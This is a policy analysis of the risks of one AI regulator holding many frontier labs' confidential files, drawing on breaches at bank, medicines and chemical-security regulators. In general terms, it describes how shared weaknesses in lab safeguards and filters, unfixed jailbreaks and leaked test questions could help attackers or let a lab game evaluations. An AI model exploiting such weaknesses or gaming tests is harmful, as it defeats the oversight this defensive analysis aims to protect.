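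Dangerous findings can also hint at how advanced a lab is. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a lab that has found verifiable evidence of danger and must decide whether to warn the public. The warning lets others prepare, for example by patching software. But more advanced labs make such findings more often, so a rival that sees the warning may conclude that it is falling behind and speed up. Advanced labs lose more when rivals speed up, so they keep quiet more often. In Ding's numerical example, 70% of labs with a dangerous finding are advanced, but only 60% of the labs that issue a public warning are.

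Someone who stole all of the regulator's files would see the findings that labs kept private as well as the public ones. Ding doesn't model theft, but does consider a rule that makes labs publish every such finding, which would put a rival in much the same position as the thief. In Ding's example, the rival speeds up after 61% of voluntary warnings, but would always speed up after a finding published under the rule.

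Ding also finds that letting labs report confidentially as well as publicly can cut the first figure from 61% to 8%, assuming the rival never sees the confidential reports. An overseer's store is this kind of confidential channel, so a theft would undo part of the benefit.

The numbers are illustrative, and there is little direct evidence of how labs react to each other's warnings. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI expanded its own cybersecurity access program shortly afterwards, but Ding notes that it's impossible to tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. A clearer case comes from mathematics. OpenAI reported that it started a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere.

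Accurate scores might make a rival behave more dangerously or less. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* finds that revealing rivals' capabilities can reduce competition if states discover that they are far apart, or intensify it if they discover that they are close. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that leaders who wrongly believe they are in a close race may take reckless risks, and advises using intelligence resources to find out how far a rival has really got. A state that stole the four invented files might give up on catching Birch this year if its own model scored 30, but would have reason to cut corners on safety if its model scored 68.

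### Safety cases

A rival state that reads a safety case can see where a lab's evidence is thin, but some parts of the case are much more sensitive than others. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, distinguish alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch particular violations by users or by the model itself. They think describing how a lab trains its model to follow written principles will generally not expose a specific vulnerability, but describing a particular monitor or filter could.

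If each lab's safeguards have different weaknesses, the safety cases are additive, because every file gives an attacker another way in. If the labs share a weakness, the safety cases are complementary. An attacker who reads only Alder's safety case can't tell whether an attack on Alder's filter would work elsewhere, and may decide that developing one isn't worth months of effort. If the attacker also learns that Cedar and Elm depend on the same kind of filter, they can expect the same work to help them attack all three labs.

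Safety cases also describe methods that a rival might want to copy, such as ways of training a monitor to spot bad behavior. Finding the same method in three files can be valuable to a reader who doubts the first file. One lab's success might be luck or exaggeration, and a rival may not want to use a year's computing power on the method because of one report. If one report is too little to act on and three are enough, the reports are complementary even though they describe the same thing. The Soviet Union, for example, received the American plutonium bomb design from two spies, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, and the match between their reports helped convince its leaders that the design was not disinformation.

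This agreement is stronger evidence if the labs reached it independently. Researchers move between labs and read the same papers, so three labs may have copied one idea that none of them has tested properly. A combined file with dates and experimental details could help a thief tell whether the labs copied the idea or each found it independently.

### Roadmaps

A rival state learns about one lab's plans from each roadmap, so the value of having several is mostly the sum of their separate values. Learning that Alder will release on March 10 doesn't make Birch's release date more or less useful to a state that simply wants to know both.

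Roadmaps are more useful together than separately for answering questions about the whole industry. A state planning its own launch might look for a period with no releases, like the one between April 2 and June 15, but a single missing roadmap could include a release in the middle of it. Predicting a chip shortage also requires adding up every lab's plans.

Some of the most useful combinations of information come from a single lab's file. A thief who has Elm's score and release date can work out that a model with strong hacking skills will be on sale in mid-June. An overseer could prevent this by keeping each lab's roadmap separate from its test results. Keeping different labs' files separate would not help.

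### Incident reports

An incident report describes something that went wrong, often before the lab has fixed it. California gives labs 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the EU Code of Practice allows between 2 and 15 days depending on severity. These deadlines help an overseer warn others in time, but they also mean the newest reports it holds may describe weaknesses that still exist.

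Reports are additive when the incidents are unrelated, and redundant when several labs report the same flaw in the same words. They can be complementary when incidents that look different have a common cause. If Alder, Cedar and Elm each report that a few harmful requests got through their filters in the same week, a reader with all three reports might trace the problem to supplier P, while a reader with only one would probably blame the lab that filed it.

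A breach in 2026 showed that an attack on one shared supplier can put several labs' information at risk. Mercor recruits experts to produce training data for customers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that attackers reached Mercor through LiteLLM, software it used. According to The Next Web (2026), the breach may have exposed how several labs choose and label their data, along with their training strategies, and several labs began investigating what they had lost.

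Mercor's best-known customers were already public, so a thief could have chosen it as a target without an overseer's files. The overseer's reports would reveal more about dependencies that nobody advertises, such as a software library that four labs' suppliers all use.

### Internal deployment and security

Labs use their most capable models internally, often before releasing them, to write code, run experiments and produce training data. Charnock and colleagues propose that labs tell outsiders about these models' capabilities and uses, the safety measures around them, and the rules for staff. For each kind of information, they ask what a lab might reasonably want to keep secret.

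The sensitive details about capabilities are how much computing power a lab devotes to internal models and how those models are related to its public ones. Knowing how they are related could let a competitor learn about a new training run well before release. Labs also worry about revealing where they use models in the training pipeline, or an entirely new use. The most dangerous details concern safety and security: the design of specific monitors, how the lab tests them, the weaknesses those tests found, and the measures that protect models from theft. Information about staff rules is mostly embarrassing, though it can include who has access to which models.

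A rival state can use one lab's description to judge how far that lab has automated its own research, and all the labs' descriptions together to see whether the whole industry is moving the same way. A shift of computing power to internal models at Birch alone might be a quirk of its strategy. But if all four labs made that shift in the same quarter, a rival might conclude that AI is now speeding up AI research and shift its own computing power too. Charnock and colleagues warn that even one lab's public disclosure of such a shift could push competitors to accelerate.

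Descriptions of security are redundant for a thief who wants to break into one lab, but they can still do a lot of harm. In the last column of the second table, stealing one file raises the thief's chance of success from 25% to 44%, the largest single step in the column. An overseer gains little protection by removing one lab's description from a store of four.

Charnock and colleagues think labs can manage most of these risks by publishing summaries and sending the sensitive details to trusted evaluators and regulators. They name California's Office of Emergency Services and the EU AI Office as possible recipients. This is a sensible way to keep the details from competitors, but if every lab does this, the regulators will hold the details that the labs thought too dangerous to publish. The paper considers secure file transfer and redaction, but not what happens when one recipient accumulates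 files from every lab.

Some of this comparison has already happened outside government. Charnock and colleagues mention that the evaluator METR carried out the first assessment of these risks to cover several companies, and that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each opened their strongest internal models to it.

### RUSI's catalogue of risks

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, has published a detailed list of what can go wrong when labs let outsiders test their models. For this May 2026 report, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, consulted 39 experts, mainly through three workshops. Google supported the project. The report describes seven categories of risk:

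- model theft, in which someone gets a working copy of the model, either by copying its weights or by training another model on its answers
- capability reconstruction, in which someone learns enough about how the lab built the model to make a similar one
- model manipulation, such as poisoning the training data or removing safety controls
- jailbreaks and other ways around safeguards
- accidental exposure of sensitive information
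- credential compromise, in which an attacker gets hold of a tester's login
- access persistence, in which a tester's access stays open after the work ends and an attacker uses it

Hurel and colleagues treat weaponisation, meaning the use of a model to do real harm, as a possible outcome of these risks. Their Access–Risk Matrix rates each type of access as a low, medium or high contributor to each risk. They count six types of access in some parts of their report and seven in others, but the matrix has eight rows.

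RUSI rates the risk from access to evaluation data and results as high for accidental exposure, medium for capability reconstruction, jailbreaks and credential compromise, and low for manipulation and weaponisation. This makes them among the least risky types of access overall. It rates training data as high risk for capability reconstruction because the data includes the lab's methods. These ratings are indicative, and RUSI expects them to change as evidence accumulates.

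The ratings for evaluation results are a poor guide to the risk of an overseer's own store. The project covered private evaluation companies and independent researchers, and explicitly excluded government regulators. Its matrix rates access to a model, but doesn't cover how the risk changes when one organization holds results from every competing lab. It also has no category for the harm of learning which lab leads. Hurel and colleagues note that evaluation results reveal a lab's "capability landscape and development trajectory", but they list this under capability reconstruction, where it matters only if it helps someone build a model.

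### Is the overseer the richer target?

For a state that wants to copy or run a frontier model, the lab is the better target, because an overseer may never receive the model's weights, code or training methods. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* warns that stolen weights could let competing states catch up more quickly, which a stolen test score can't do. Players in simulated AI races seem to agree, since *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) lists the theft of weights or algorithmic secrets among the most common events across all its games. This is evidence of what the players expected states to do, not of what states will do.

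Like an overseer, a supplier such as Mercor can hold information from several labs, including details of training strategies that no overseer has asked for.

Much of the overseer's file may also be public. Labs publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Charnock and colleagues note that these cards routinely include scores on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, which test AI research and software engineering. Anthropic published detailed benchmark results for Claude Mythos Preview while the model was still unreleased, and reported that staff who used it were on average four times as productive. OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents. A thief who wants to rank released models on standard tests can use the published system cards and would gain almost nothing from the overseer's copy.

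Plans and scores also lose value quickly. If the thief steals the four invented files on March 1, Alder's release date will be secret for nine more days, and anyone can test the model once it is out. Elm's score will stay secret until June, but a rival that takes four months to analyze it will learn little that it couldn't soon find out for itself.

This objection is weaker for a store that the labs keep updating. California collects summaries of internal risk every quarter, and New York requires similar confidential ones. Charnock and colleagues recommend a new report every 90 days, or sooner if a lab's use of its internal models changes significantly. If the four labs reported every 90 days on evenly staggered dates, their latest reports would average about six weeks old whenever a thief broke in. Older reports would still be useful because they would show how fast each lab had been moving.

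Given these objections, a thief would gain little from scores on released models, release dates a few days away, or general accounts of how labs train for good behavior. Matched test results on unreleased models are still valuable, but only for weeks or months. They are also the only documents that would let a rival measure the current gap between labs, since each lab knows only its own results.

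Labs don't publish the unfixed weaknesses in their safeguards, and one lab's files can't show which of them its competitors share. A shared weakness also stays useful to an attacker until the last lab has fixed it. The safety cases and incident reports that describe these weaknesses are therefore among the most dangerous documents the regulator holds, along with any notes in which its staff have matched weaknesses across labs.

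Details of how labs protect their models also remain useful, because security arrangements tend to change more slowly than scores. They matter most to a state that wants to steal the weights. Even if it has no interest in ranking the labs, such a state could break into the regulator first to find out which lab is easiest to steal from.

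## Breaches of regulators that held many companies' files

Since 2020, hackers have broken into at least three regulators that held confidential files from many companies: an American bank regulator, the European Union's medicines regulator, and the American agency that ran a security program for chemical plants. Their files included vulnerability assessments, unpublished research and plans for guarding dangerous materials, which resemble what an AI regulator collects.

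### The American bank regulator

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the US Treasury, supervises national banks. In September 2024 it oversaw 1,040 of them, which held about two-thirds of all US bank assets, according to the OCC's *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2025). Banks regularly send the OCC reports on their cyber defenses and assessments of their vulnerabilities, as Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues reported in *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (2025). They also send the contents of National Security Letters, which are government demands for information and can identify the secret targets of terrorism and espionage investigations.

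The intruder got in through a service account, an account that software uses for routine jobs. The OCC (2025) told bank chief executives in a letter that the account had administrator privileges, which let the intruder open staff emails and attachments. On February 11, 2025, Microsoft, which hosted the mailboxes, warned the OCC of unusual activity on the account. Someone was logging in through a commercial VPN, which hides a user's location. The OCC disabled the account the next day.

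By then the intruder had been reading the agency's mail for about 21 months. Banking Dive, citing a Bloomberg story about a draft letter to Congress, reported that the access began in May 2023 and covered roughly 150,000 emails from more than 100 accounts, including those of senior deputy comptrollers. That averages about 70 emails per account per month, which seems low for senior officials. The intruder may have picked out particular messages, or had access to some accounts for only part of the period.

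The OCC's security reviews did not catch the intrusion. The inspector general's audit for fiscal year 2024 rated the agency's security program Level 4 on a five-level scale while the intruder was inside. In March 2024, an outside firm found no sign of a sophisticated intruder on the OCC's on-premise network, which may well have been correct, because this intruder was in the cloud email system.

The contents of the emails are less clear. The OCC (2025) told Congress on April 8 that they included "highly sensitive information relating to the financial condition" of banks. A week later the agency was still reading them and checking whether any had turned up on the dark web, according to American Banker's *OCC unsure if hacked bank data was sold on dark web*. Robertson and colleagues reported that the OCC had not yet told banks whether the emails described weak points in their networks.

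### How the banks responded

In its first public notice, on February 26, the OCC (2025) reported "no indication of any impact to the financial sector". Sagalow (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, noted that many banks did not know about the breach until news stories appeared in April. The OCC's letter to chief executives is dated April 14, two months after Microsoft's warning, whereas banks must report their own serious security incidents to the OCC within 36 hours.

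In the letter, the OCC promised to tell each bank if the intruder had seen information specific to it. It also promised to send every bank the email domains found in the compromised messages, so that the bank could work out what it might have sent. The security firm Mandiant was already examining BankNet, the portal through which banks communicate with the OCC, and the agency's system for transferring large files.

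JPMorgan Chase and BNY stopped sending the OCC information electronically because they worried about risks to their own networks, according to Robertson and colleagues' unnamed sources. Bank of America did the same, Banking Dive reported. The OCC's on-site examiners kept their access to bank information, so supervision continued, but David Weber, a former enforcement lawyer at the OCC, called the banks' decision "historic" and described it as a breakdown of the agency's authority to examine them.

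Citigroup kept sharing information as before. Two explanations are possible, and both may be true. Robertson and colleagues pointed out that Citi was under a consent order, a binding agreement to fix problems the OCC had found, and so faced tighter oversight than its peers. If the order was a reason, a company already in trouble with its regulator may feel unable to protect itself from that regulator's poor security. A source also told Banking Dive that Citi hadn't been sending classified information by email, in which case it had less to lose by continuing to share.

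The law requires banks to submit to examination, but three of the largest still restricted what they sent. Labs that let CAISI test their models do so voluntarily, so they could stop altogether after a similar breach. An overseer whose files are stolen could therefore lose future access just when it needs the labs' help to find out which weaknesses the thief now knows about.

It is unclear when, or whether, JPMorgan and BNY resumed electronic sharing. In a June 2025 letter to the Treasury secretary, SIFMA (2025) and three other trade groups wrote that banks were still in the process of reconnecting. They complained that some examiners had kept asking for sensitive files through the usual channels while headquarters was investigating. They also warned that forcing banks to reconnect too early could make them break their own rules on risky suppliers. They described federal agencies' systems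 as "concentrated repositories of sensitive information on multiple regulated entities", which is close to a definition of aggregation risk.

In February 2026, an outside researcher told the OCC about a flaw in its BankNet portal and several related systems, including the one for large files. The agency fixed the flaw the next day and kept the systems offline while officials reviewed months of activity logs. The OCC (2026) concluded that only the researcher had got in and that no data had been lost. Mandiant had at least started to review two of these systems ten months earlier, so it may have missed the flaw, or the flaw may have appeared later.

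In July 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation announced a joint approach to highly sensitive information. ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies promise new approach for handling sensitive information* (2026) discussed it alongside the OCC breach. The agencies promised to notify banks of a material breach within 72 hours, according to the OCC's *Examinations* (2026). They also described ways to collect and store less of this information, such as reading it at the bank. So even if every bank has reconnected, the most sensitive files may no longer go to the regulator.

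### The European Medicines Agency

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) in Amsterdam assesses new medicines for the EU, so drug companies send it their laboratory and clinical trial data. In December 2020 it was weeks away from deciding on the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna COVID-19 vaccines. It was also reviewing vaccines from AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson, as Kemp and Hennop reported in *Vaccine documents hacked at EU medicines agency* (2020).

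The intruder used a staff member's account, and the agency discovered the breach because of logins at unusual times. The intruder had also got past two-step verification, which asks for a second proof of identity after the password. DutchNews' *EMA hack was a targeted attack by foreign power, NOS source claims* (2020) reported that nobody had explained how. The EMA found that the breach was limited to one IT application.

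The Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant reported that Russian spies had access for more than a month, and that Chinese spies had broken in separately earlier that year through a German university (Gizmodo, *Chinese and Russian Hackers Reportedly Stole Vaccine Data from European Drug Regulator*). This is the best information on how long the breach lasted, but it comes from unnamed sources, whom Reuters (2021) described as close to the investigation. The EMA had not named a culprit.

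Pfizer and BioNTech confirmed that the intruder had seen documents about their vaccine, but said their own systems had not been breached. RAPS reported that the breach also exposed documents Moderna had exchanged with the regulator before formally submitting its vaccine. According to Gizmodo, the Russian intruders seemed most interested in where Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine would be shipped and how much buyers had ordered.

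The EMA kept to its timetable for approving the vaccines, but in January 2021 it announced that some of the stolen material had been leaked online. The leaked files included emails from the agency's top managers, confidential staff reports and presentations by Pfizer and BioNTech. *Hack & Leak EMA ondermijnt vertrouwen Nederlanders in vaccins vooralsnog niet*, a government analyst's note from the Dutch Ministry of Health, put the leak at about 20 documents and 900 pages and warned that the thieves had published only part of what they took.

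### Why altered documents are a separate harm

On January 15, 2021, the EMA said that the thieves had "manipulated" some of the correspondence before publishing it, in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. Ten days later it narrowed this account, saying that the individual emails were authentic but that the thieves had selected and combined material from different users, taken screenshots from several folders and mailboxes, and added their own titles.

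Altered documents do harm by leading other people to believe something false, whereas an ordinary theft does harm because the thief learns something true. The EMA thieves arranged real items to mislead, while an analyst who pieces together a mosaic does so to learn a secret.

A regulator's internal emails are easy to use misleadingly because its staff are supposed to raise doubts. The leaked papers reportedly showed that EMA staff still had questions about the vaccine in late November and that the agency felt strong pressure from the European Commission to approve it quickly. The Dutch news site Follow the Money studied the papers and could not tell whether any questions had gone unanswered or whether the pressure had affected the timing. The same emails could look like proof that officials had approved an unsafe vaccine if they were given a misleading title.

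Altered documents are also hard to rebut, because the most convincing answer, publishing the originals, would reveal more of the confidential file. The EMA reportedly refused to show journalists evidence of the manipulation, citing the police investigation, and DW's *Hackers 'manipulated' stolen COVID vaccine papers* (2021) noted that the agency had not specified which information was different. The public therefore had to decide whether to trust the agency or the documents, which were largely real.

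A thief can keep an altered document until it will do the most damage, whereas a stolen test score loses value as it ages. The Dutch analyst expected the EMA to approve AstraZeneca's vaccine soon, and thought the approval would be a perfect opportunity to spread more disinformation with the stolen papers.

The first leak seems to have done little damage in the Netherlands. Conspiracy theorists and vaccine skeptics shared the story eagerly and then moved on to others, while the general public's willingness to get vaccinated was rising. The analyst, writing only weeks after the leak, warned that it was too early to rule out an effect. Mezher's *Cyberattack* (2021) reports that Lukasz Olejnik, a privacy and security expert, thought the changes pointed to someone who wanted to discourage vaccination.

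A thief could do the same with files on the four invented labs. Suppose a tester at the overseer emails a colleague to ask whether Birch's filters were switched on during a test. The thief posts the email under the title "Birch fails safety test" two days before Birch releases its model. Birch could clear its name by publishing the full result, but that might show attackers how to get past its filters. Because the thief has every lab's file, they could also put a harsh email about Birch next to a friendly one about Alder and accuse the overseer of favoritism, even if the emails were about unrelated tests.

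### The chemical plant database

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, ran a program to protect chemical plants from terrorists. Companies submitted documents through an online system called the Chemical Security Assessment Tool. In a letter to the companies, CISA (2024) described the system's contents, most of which have a rough equivalent in AI oversight.

| Document | What it contained | Closest equivalent for a frontier lab |
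|---|---|---|
| Top-Screen survey | Which dangerous chemicals a site held, how it stored them, and the layout of the site | Evaluation results on dangerous abilities |
| Security Vulnerability Assessment | The site's critical assets and the gaps in its security, such as missing training or resources | The parts of a safety case that admit weaknesses |
| Site Security Plan | Existing and planned measures to meet the government's security standards | The parts of a safety case that defend the safeguards |
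| Personnel Surety submission | Names, birth dates and other details of people with access to restricted areas | A list of employees who can reach the model's weights |

The vulnerability assessments and security plans are the closest match to safety cases in any of these breaches, because together they show where a site is weak and why the company thinks its defenses are good enough. An attacker could use one plant's documents to get past its guards, and with every plant's documents could also search for a poorly guarded site that holds the right chemical.

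The intruder entered through an Ivanti Connect Secure device, which lets people log in to a network from outside. The intruder installed a web shell, a small program for running commands remotely, on the device and used it several times over two days. CISA dates the intrusion from January 23 to January 26, 2024, when it noticed the activity and took the system offline.

CISA found no evidence that the intruder had removed data or got beyond the Ivanti device. This does not prove that nothing was lost, and CISA told companies to treat their documents as possibly exposed. But each application had further controls, the files were encrypted, and the intruder's level of access did not extend to the encryption keys. The encryption makes CISA's finding more believable, because a thief who copied the files would still have needed the keys to read them.

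The letter to companies is dated June 20, nearly five months after the intrusion. Paganini explained in *CISA confirmed that its CSAT environment was breached in January* (2024) that the breach put enough people's data at risk to be a "major incident" under federal law, even without evidence of theft. CISA had never collected contact details for the workers it had vetted, which protected their privacy but meant it had to ask the companies to warn them.

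The companies' submissions dated from June 2007 to July 2023, so some were more than 16 years old. A site's layout can stay the same for decades, even if the chemicals described in an old survey are gone. CISA didn't explain in its letter why it still kept the oldest files.

CISA's expertise in computer security did not prevent the intrusion, but it may have helped the agency notice quickly. CISA found its intruder within three days, while the OCC learned of its own after 21 months, when Microsoft warned it. On February 1, 2024, days after finding the web shell, CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect their Ivanti Connect Secure devices within 48 hours.

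### Attacks on other public bodies

Breaches at the Treasury and CISA, two of the three agencies in charge of building the classified AI benchmarks, also became public in 2024. In December, the Treasury disclosed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had entered its network through an outside supplier. Robertson and colleagues noted that the hackers gained access to some unclassified documents and to Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen's computer.

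Classified benchmarks should be stored on better-protected systems than the ones these intruders reached. But many of a lab's own documents would be unclassified, and an agency could keep them on its ordinary systems.

In 2026, hackers stole about 92 gigabytes of compressed data from the European Commission's cloud after compromising a security scanner, and another group published the data. It included the contents of staff emails from dozens of EU institutions, according to The Next Web's *Hackers breached the European Commission by poisoning the security tool*. It is unclear whether any of the emails came from the Commission's AI Office or concerned AI labs, but the OCC breach showed how much company information officials' inboxes can contain.

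Spies may also attack an inspectorate in person. In 2018 Dutch authorities expelled four alleged Russian intelligence agents over an attempt to hack the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which monitors the worldwide ban on these weapons. Kemp and Hennop write that the agents' equipment was in the back of a car parked at a hotel next to the OPCW. The attempt failed, so it doesn't show how a thief would use an inspectorate's files, but it suggests that a state will take considerable risks to get them.

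### Whether thieves combined the files

There is no public evidence that the thieves in these breaches learned anything by comparing one company's files with another's. The EMA leak comes closest, because the thieves combined emails from several mailboxes. However, they did so to mislead the public, and the documents they published were about the approval of one vaccine.

This is only weak evidence that thieves don't compare files. An intelligence service that had worked out which bank was easiest to attack would have no reason to announce it, and in April 2025 it was still unclear who had broken into the OCC. If the same service later attacked that bank, investigators might not connect the two attacks. The argument that the files hold complementary information is therefore based on reasoning about their contents, not on any known theft.

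The breaches are better evidence of the risk of keeping many companies' files in one place. Intruders used a single service account to open more than 100 mailboxes at an agency that supervised over a thousand banks. At the European Medicines Agency, they used one staff account to reach documents from two competing vaccine projects. A thief would have had to break into several companies to get the same material from them directly.

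Breaches of this kind also burden companies whose information wasn't stolen. While the OCC spent weeks finding out whose information was in the stolen emails, every bank had to consider what it had sent the agency since 2023. The same uncertainty could be dangerous for a frontier lab, which would have to treat every unfixed jailbreak it had reported as known to attackers and hurry to fix it.

These cases don't show how likely a regulator is to suffer a breach, since they include only breaches that happened and were noticed. Calculating a rate would require counting every regulator that holds such files, including those never breached, and the years each has held them. Even that rate would omit undetected breaches, and the OCC's went undetected for 21 months.

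Companies suffer breaches too, and some of the same thieves would target them even if regulators held no files. In July 2020 Britain accused hackers linked to the Kremlin of targeting laboratories researching coronavirus vaccines. Hackers also tried to attack Johnson & Johnson, Novavax and AstraZeneca, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Kemp and Hennop cite. A cyberattack in late 2023 stopped the American arm of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China from clearing large numbers of trades.

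Companies might have suffered some of the loss from a regulator's breach anyway. The breach adds more to the losses of a company whose own defenses are good. In the EMA incident, for example, Pfizer and BioNTech reported no breach of their own systems, but their documents were exposed through the regulator. A poorly defended company has less to lose from a breach of its regulator, since a thief could probably have taken the same documents, and many others, directly from the company.

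## Leaks through staff, partner agencies and disclosure requests

A regulator can lose control of its files even if nobody breaks into its systems. Employees change jobs, partner agencies receive copies, members of the public request records, and other parts of the government find new uses for the information. Each of these is more dangerous when one regulator holds every lab's files, because whoever gets the information can learn about all the labs at once.

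### Staff who leave or sell what they know

Suppose an analyst at the overseer has read the files on the four invented labs and takes a job at Cedar, which had the lowest score. Without copying any documents, the analyst could tell Cedar's managers from memory that Birch leads, that Elm is two points behind and that Birch will release in April. An analyst from an office that covered only Birch could tell Cedar about just one rival.

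A similar leak happened in accounting. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit American companies. In 2015 one of its officials, Brian Sweet, left to join KPMG, one of those firms. POGO's *How Accountants Took Washington’s Revolving Door to a Criminal Extreme* describes Sweet's first week. On the first day, KPMG executives asked him about the board's inspection plans over lunch. On the second, his boss's boss told him to remember where his paycheck came from. On the fourth, Sweet told his new boss, Thomas Whittle, that he knew which audits the board would inspect that year and had taken documents with him. Whittle asked for the list that evening.

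The leaks continued after Sweet's arrival. The Department of Justice alleged that the scheme ran from 2015 to 2017 and that an inspections leader still working at the board joined it in the fall of 2015. A former employee can therefore give outsiders a way to reach colleagues who still have access.

KPMG wanted the list to do better in inspections, not to learn its competitors' secrets. The closest equivalent for a frontier lab would be the overseer's test questions. A lab that had them in advance could train its model to pass, and the overseer would have to write new ones to compare that lab with the others again.

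The prosecutions eventually failed. Two defendants' 2019 wire fraud convictions depended on treating the board's confidential information as property. In 2022 an appeals court ruled in another case, *United States v. Blaszczak*, that advance information about an agency's plans was not property under the fraud laws. King & Spalding's *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader* (2023) reports that the court then granted the government's request to send the KPMG case back to the trial court for dismissal. Sweet, Whittle and a third person who had pleaded guilty also had their convictions thrown out, according to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out*.

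This ruling may not protect someone who leaks a lab's own secrets, which are more clearly property. Federal employees who disclose a company's trade secrets can also face charges under the Trade Secrets Act. But prosecutors might struggle to bring a fraud case against a tester who told a lab which models the overseer planned to examine next month.

Foreign intelligence services also recruit insiders. In July 2026, a judge sentenced John Rogers, a former senior adviser to the Federal Reserve, to 38 months in prison for lying to investigators about sharing restricted information with Chinese intelligence operatives (Singh, 2026, *Ex-Federal Reserve adviser sentenced to prison for lying about China ties*). Prosecutors had originally accused Rogers of conspiring to steal trade secrets, and the US attorney said the leaks had gone on for years. The conviction was for the lies, so it doesn't establish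 what China learned. Defenses against hackers do little to stop insiders like this, because they already have permission to read the files.

The risk also grows with the number of people who can read the files. Suppose 30 analysts can read every lab's file, and each has a 1% chance of leaking in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. If only five analysts had access, it would be about 5%. If the 30 analysts could each read only one lab's file, the chance would still be about 26%, but each leak would expose one lab instead of all of them.

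CAISI and AISI do not appear to have published their own rules on where testers may work after they leave. General American rules on former officials mostly restrict lobbying and don't stop a tester from joining a lab. A six-month waiting period would make most of the scores and release dates a tester remembers useless to a new employer, but it would help less with what they remember about security arrangements. It would also make hiring harder, since many of the people who can test frontier models could work at a lab instead.

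### Partner institutes

Several countries have institutes that test AI models, and they formed an international network in 2024. Lara Thurnherr's *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* considers what the British and American institutes should give the other members. Sharing helps the institutes agree on standards, so labs face fewer conflicting demands and have less reason to move to the most lenient country. It also saves small institutes from repeating each other's work.

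Thurnherr sorts types of information into three tiers by how much trust sharing them requires. The tier depends on whether the information is proprietary or otherwise sensitive, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable models or misuse existing ones.

| Tier | Examples | What to do by default |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Standards for testing and risk management; testing software; definitions of an AI incident; lessons on running an institute | Share with the whole network |
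| "Gray Area" | Test results, once the model is released; detailed testing methods; forecasts of future abilities; early research | Decide case by case |
| "High Trust" | Test results and model access before release; reports of cyber incidents at labs; weights and other proprietary details | Withhold from the network, but perhaps share with a trusted ally |

Thurnherr warns that every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Leaked test results could point a rival toward research it would not otherwise have considered promising. A leak could also make the labs distrust the institutes and withhold information, and the institutes may not know enough about the labs' work to ask for it. Thurnherr expects trust to matter less if the institutes gain legal powers, but large banks restricted what they sent the OCC after its breach despite its legal powers. An overseer that leaks several labs'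 information could lose the trust of all of them at once.

The tiers are a sensible starting point, but they treat each type of information separately. Forecasts, for example, fall in the "Gray Area", but how much a forecast reveals depends on what the forecaster has read. An overseer with every lab's roadmap could tell its partners that a model with strong hacking skills will be on sale by mid-June. The forecast doesn't name Elm or quote from its file, so Elm might never hear about it or have a chance to object. But a partner who knew roughly what the other labs were doing could work out that the model was Elm's. A forecast from an office that had read only one roadmap would be less accurate, and so less useful to a thief.

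The number of possible recipients is growing. Germany's National Security Council decided on June 8, 2026 to create an AI Security Institute (LawAI, *Germany Establishes an AI Security Institute*, 2026). The American testing framework is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it bars officials from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

### Protect Democracy's request for the testing framework

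A rival could in principle learn about a lab by requesting its overseer's records under FOIA. The most prominent recent request was for the overseer's rules, and so far it has revealed almost nothing about the rules or the labs.

On August 7, 2026, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked four federal agencies for the voluntary testing framework created under the June executive order. It also asked which companies were taking part, on what terms and under what legal authority. It sued on September 1, according to its article *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Within about two weeks, the government released 132 pages with nearly all of the text redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them except that Michael Kratsios, the president's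 science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had been part of the discussions.

Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director sent a response covering all four agencies and refused to release any part of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the index that came with the response.

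| Records withheld | Pages | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; internal deliberations |
| A draft executive order from May, cited as the record on legal authority | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling labs which "trusted partners" could have a model early | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

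The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, yet a White House official suggested in August that the framework was unclassified. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) quotes the unnamed official as saying that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The official may have been mistaken, or the framework may have been classified later. The 2009 order permits classification even after someone has requested a document, but under stricter conditions.

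The 28 messages show why it is hard to protect the labs while letting the public check the overseer. The government is withholding them on the grounds that it drew up the list of trusted partners from confidential customer lists. Labs have good reason to hide their customers from competitors, and a spy would like to know which organizations will receive a powerful model first. But anyone checking whether officials choose partners fairly or reward their friends needs those same names, and the messages are some of the best evidence on that question.

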